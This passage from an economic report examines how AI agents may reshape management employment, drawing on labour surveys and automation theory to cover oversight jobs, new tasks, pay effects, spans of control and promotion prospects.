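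Existing occupations can at least help estimate how many new oversight jobs it would take to offset cuts in management. The employer survey counts about 417,000 compliance officers, who check whether companies and people follow laws and regulations. If companies hired that many people to oversee AI, the new jobs would offset a 3.7% cut in management jobs. Compliance officers earn $88,400 a year on average and managers earn $145,260, so if the new jobs paid the same as compliance work, they would cost as much as about 254,000 managers, or 2.3% of the total.

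Full-time specialist jobs are therefore unlikely to replace many of the management jobs at stake, unless they become far more common than compliance officer jobs are now. Oversight could still add up to a lot of work if people with ordinary titles do it. If the 31.3 million people in management, business and financial occupations each spent one hour a week briefing and checking agents, their combined time would equal that of 783,000 full-time employees, but a count of jobs would not show this work.

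People who aren't classified as managers have long done coordination work. The employer survey lists 1.07 million project management specialists, whose job is to keep other people's work on schedule, and classifies them as business and financial staff rather than managers. A company that cut a management layer and hired project managers to run agents would therefore have less management by the official definition.

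The best direct evidence on new tasks comes from Denmark, where the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots could affect, including accounting, software development, teaching and office work. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had created new tasks for 8.4% of workers, including some who didn't use the tools themselves, such as teachers who now had to work out whether students had used ChatGPT for their homework. Users saved about 3% of their working time on average, and neither pay nor recorded hours changed measurably.

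If every worker had saved 3% of their time, the 8.4% with new tasks would have had to spend a little over a third of their time on those tasks to cancel the savings. The 3% is an overestimate because not everyone used chatbots. Workers with new tasks probably spent less time on them than that, so chatbots most likely saved some time overall. Humlum and Vestergaard ran their surveys in late 2023 and 2024, and they didn't study managers as an occupation. An agent that closes complaints by itself should save more time than a chatbot but also create more checking, so the Danish result is only a starting point for judging the balance today.

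Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's theory of automation explains why that balance matters. The *displacement effect* is the loss of people's tasks to automation. Automation also makes products cheaper, which raises demand for them and so for the tasks people still do. The *reinstatement effect* is the creation, through technology, of new tasks that people do better than machines. In the American data they studied, displacement and reinstatement roughly offset each other for four decades after the Second World War. Since the late 1980s, displacement has been faster and reinstatement slower.

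Under the theory, a company that spends 100 hours a week on coordination and hands 40 of them to agents has 60 left for people. If the company grows by 10% because its products are cheaper, those 60 hours become 66. New work, such as writing rules for agents and sampling their output, then has to add 34 hours to bring people's coordination time back to 100. If agents are only slightly cheaper than the staff they replace, the company hardly grows, and nearly all of the 40 lost hours have to come from new tasks. A company that uses mediocre agents to remove managers therefore harms its managers as a group more than one that uses excellent agents and expands.

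### Who gains and who loses

The effect on each person depends partly on whether agents work alone or only advise. Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs model both kinds of AI in a knowledge hierarchy like Garicano's. In their model, AI that only advises competes with managers, who also answer workers' questions. This lowers the price of help, and the least knowledgeable workers gain most because they need it most. AI that can work by itself also competes with workers. Companies can then run large numbers of AI workers and need human experts for the problems the AI can't solve, so the most knowledgeable people gain most. Total output is higher when AI can work by itself.

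People whose knowledge is close to the AI's are in the worst position when AI works alone, because an employer can rent the AI instead. As models improve, people higher in the hierarchy end up in this position. A junior analyst may know about as much as an agent this year, and her manager may in two years. The theory probably exaggerates how exposed managers are, because it leaves out accountability and relationships with people, the two parts of a manager's job that agents seem least likely to take over.

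Pay in job advertisements loosely fits the autonomous case. Revelio Labs (2025) found that advertised pay had lagged most for early-career jobs, held up slightly better for middle and senior managers, and risen substantially for top executives. The data end in early 2025, before companies had many autonomous agents, so a weak market for graduates is a simpler explanation. Pay could also rise for the managers who remain because each has more subordinates, as in Farach's model.

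Those managers may not feel better off. Fortune (2026) cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 75% of human resources leaders said managers were already overwhelmed by their growing responsibilities. The survey gives the opinions of HR leaders and doesn't measure managers' hours. Gallup polled managers themselves and found some of the sharpest drops in workplace satisfaction among them.

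Wider spans of control are an obvious cause, but how much they have widened is uncertain. Axios' *Middle managers fade as AI rises* (2025) reports that the payroll company Gusto found nearly six workers per manager at 8,500 small businesses, up from a little over three in 2019. If that had happened everywhere, the number of managers nationally would have roughly halved. But the household survey shows about 6.7 other workers per manager in both 2023 and 2026. Much of Gusto's increase may date from before 2023 or be particular to small companies, so it is poor evidence about large ones.

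Where spans of control do widen, people further down have fewer jobs to move up to. If a company fills all its management posts from within, a worker's average chance of promotion each year is the share of management posts that open up divided by the span. In the earlier example, 18% of posts opened up in a good year and 10.5% in a slow one.

| | Span of 6 | Span of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Openings for 18% of posts a year | 1 in 33 | 1 in 67 |
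| Openings for 10.5% of posts a year | 1 in 57 | 1 in 114 |

When managers stay in their jobs, the chance of promotion falls almost as much as it does when the number of people each manager oversees doubles. Low turnover would therefore have slowed careers even without AI agents. Slow careers are also not new. CBS News' *Nearly 1 in 4 white-collar workers is stuck in a mid-career stall* reports on research that followed 1.3 million mid-career professionals over 25 years, most of which came before generative AI, and found that 24.2% had gone at least five years without a promotion or meaningful raise.

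Companies may eventually run short of people who know how to manage. *Workforce in motion*, from a consulting firm (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), projects that management will be among the occupations that grow most over the next decade and office support among those that shrink. If that is right, companies will want more managers while hiring fewer of the junior staff who used to become managers.

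Suppose a company hires 1,000 juniors a year, 400 are still there after eight years, and it then needs 100 new managers. It has four candidates for each post. If it hires only 500 juniors, it has two, and it won't notice the smaller pool until eight years later. *Skill Deprioritization* adds that companies will find it harder to tell the candidates apart when AI has done part of each one's work.

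A company could try to make up for this by letting juniors run agents early in their careers. That would teach them to explain a task, spot a bad result and decide what to hand over, which are useful parts of a manager's job. They would still have to learn with people how to handle requests for raises, resentment between colleagues and telling someone they won't be promoted. The managers teaching them may have twice as many subordinates, and so half as much time for each.
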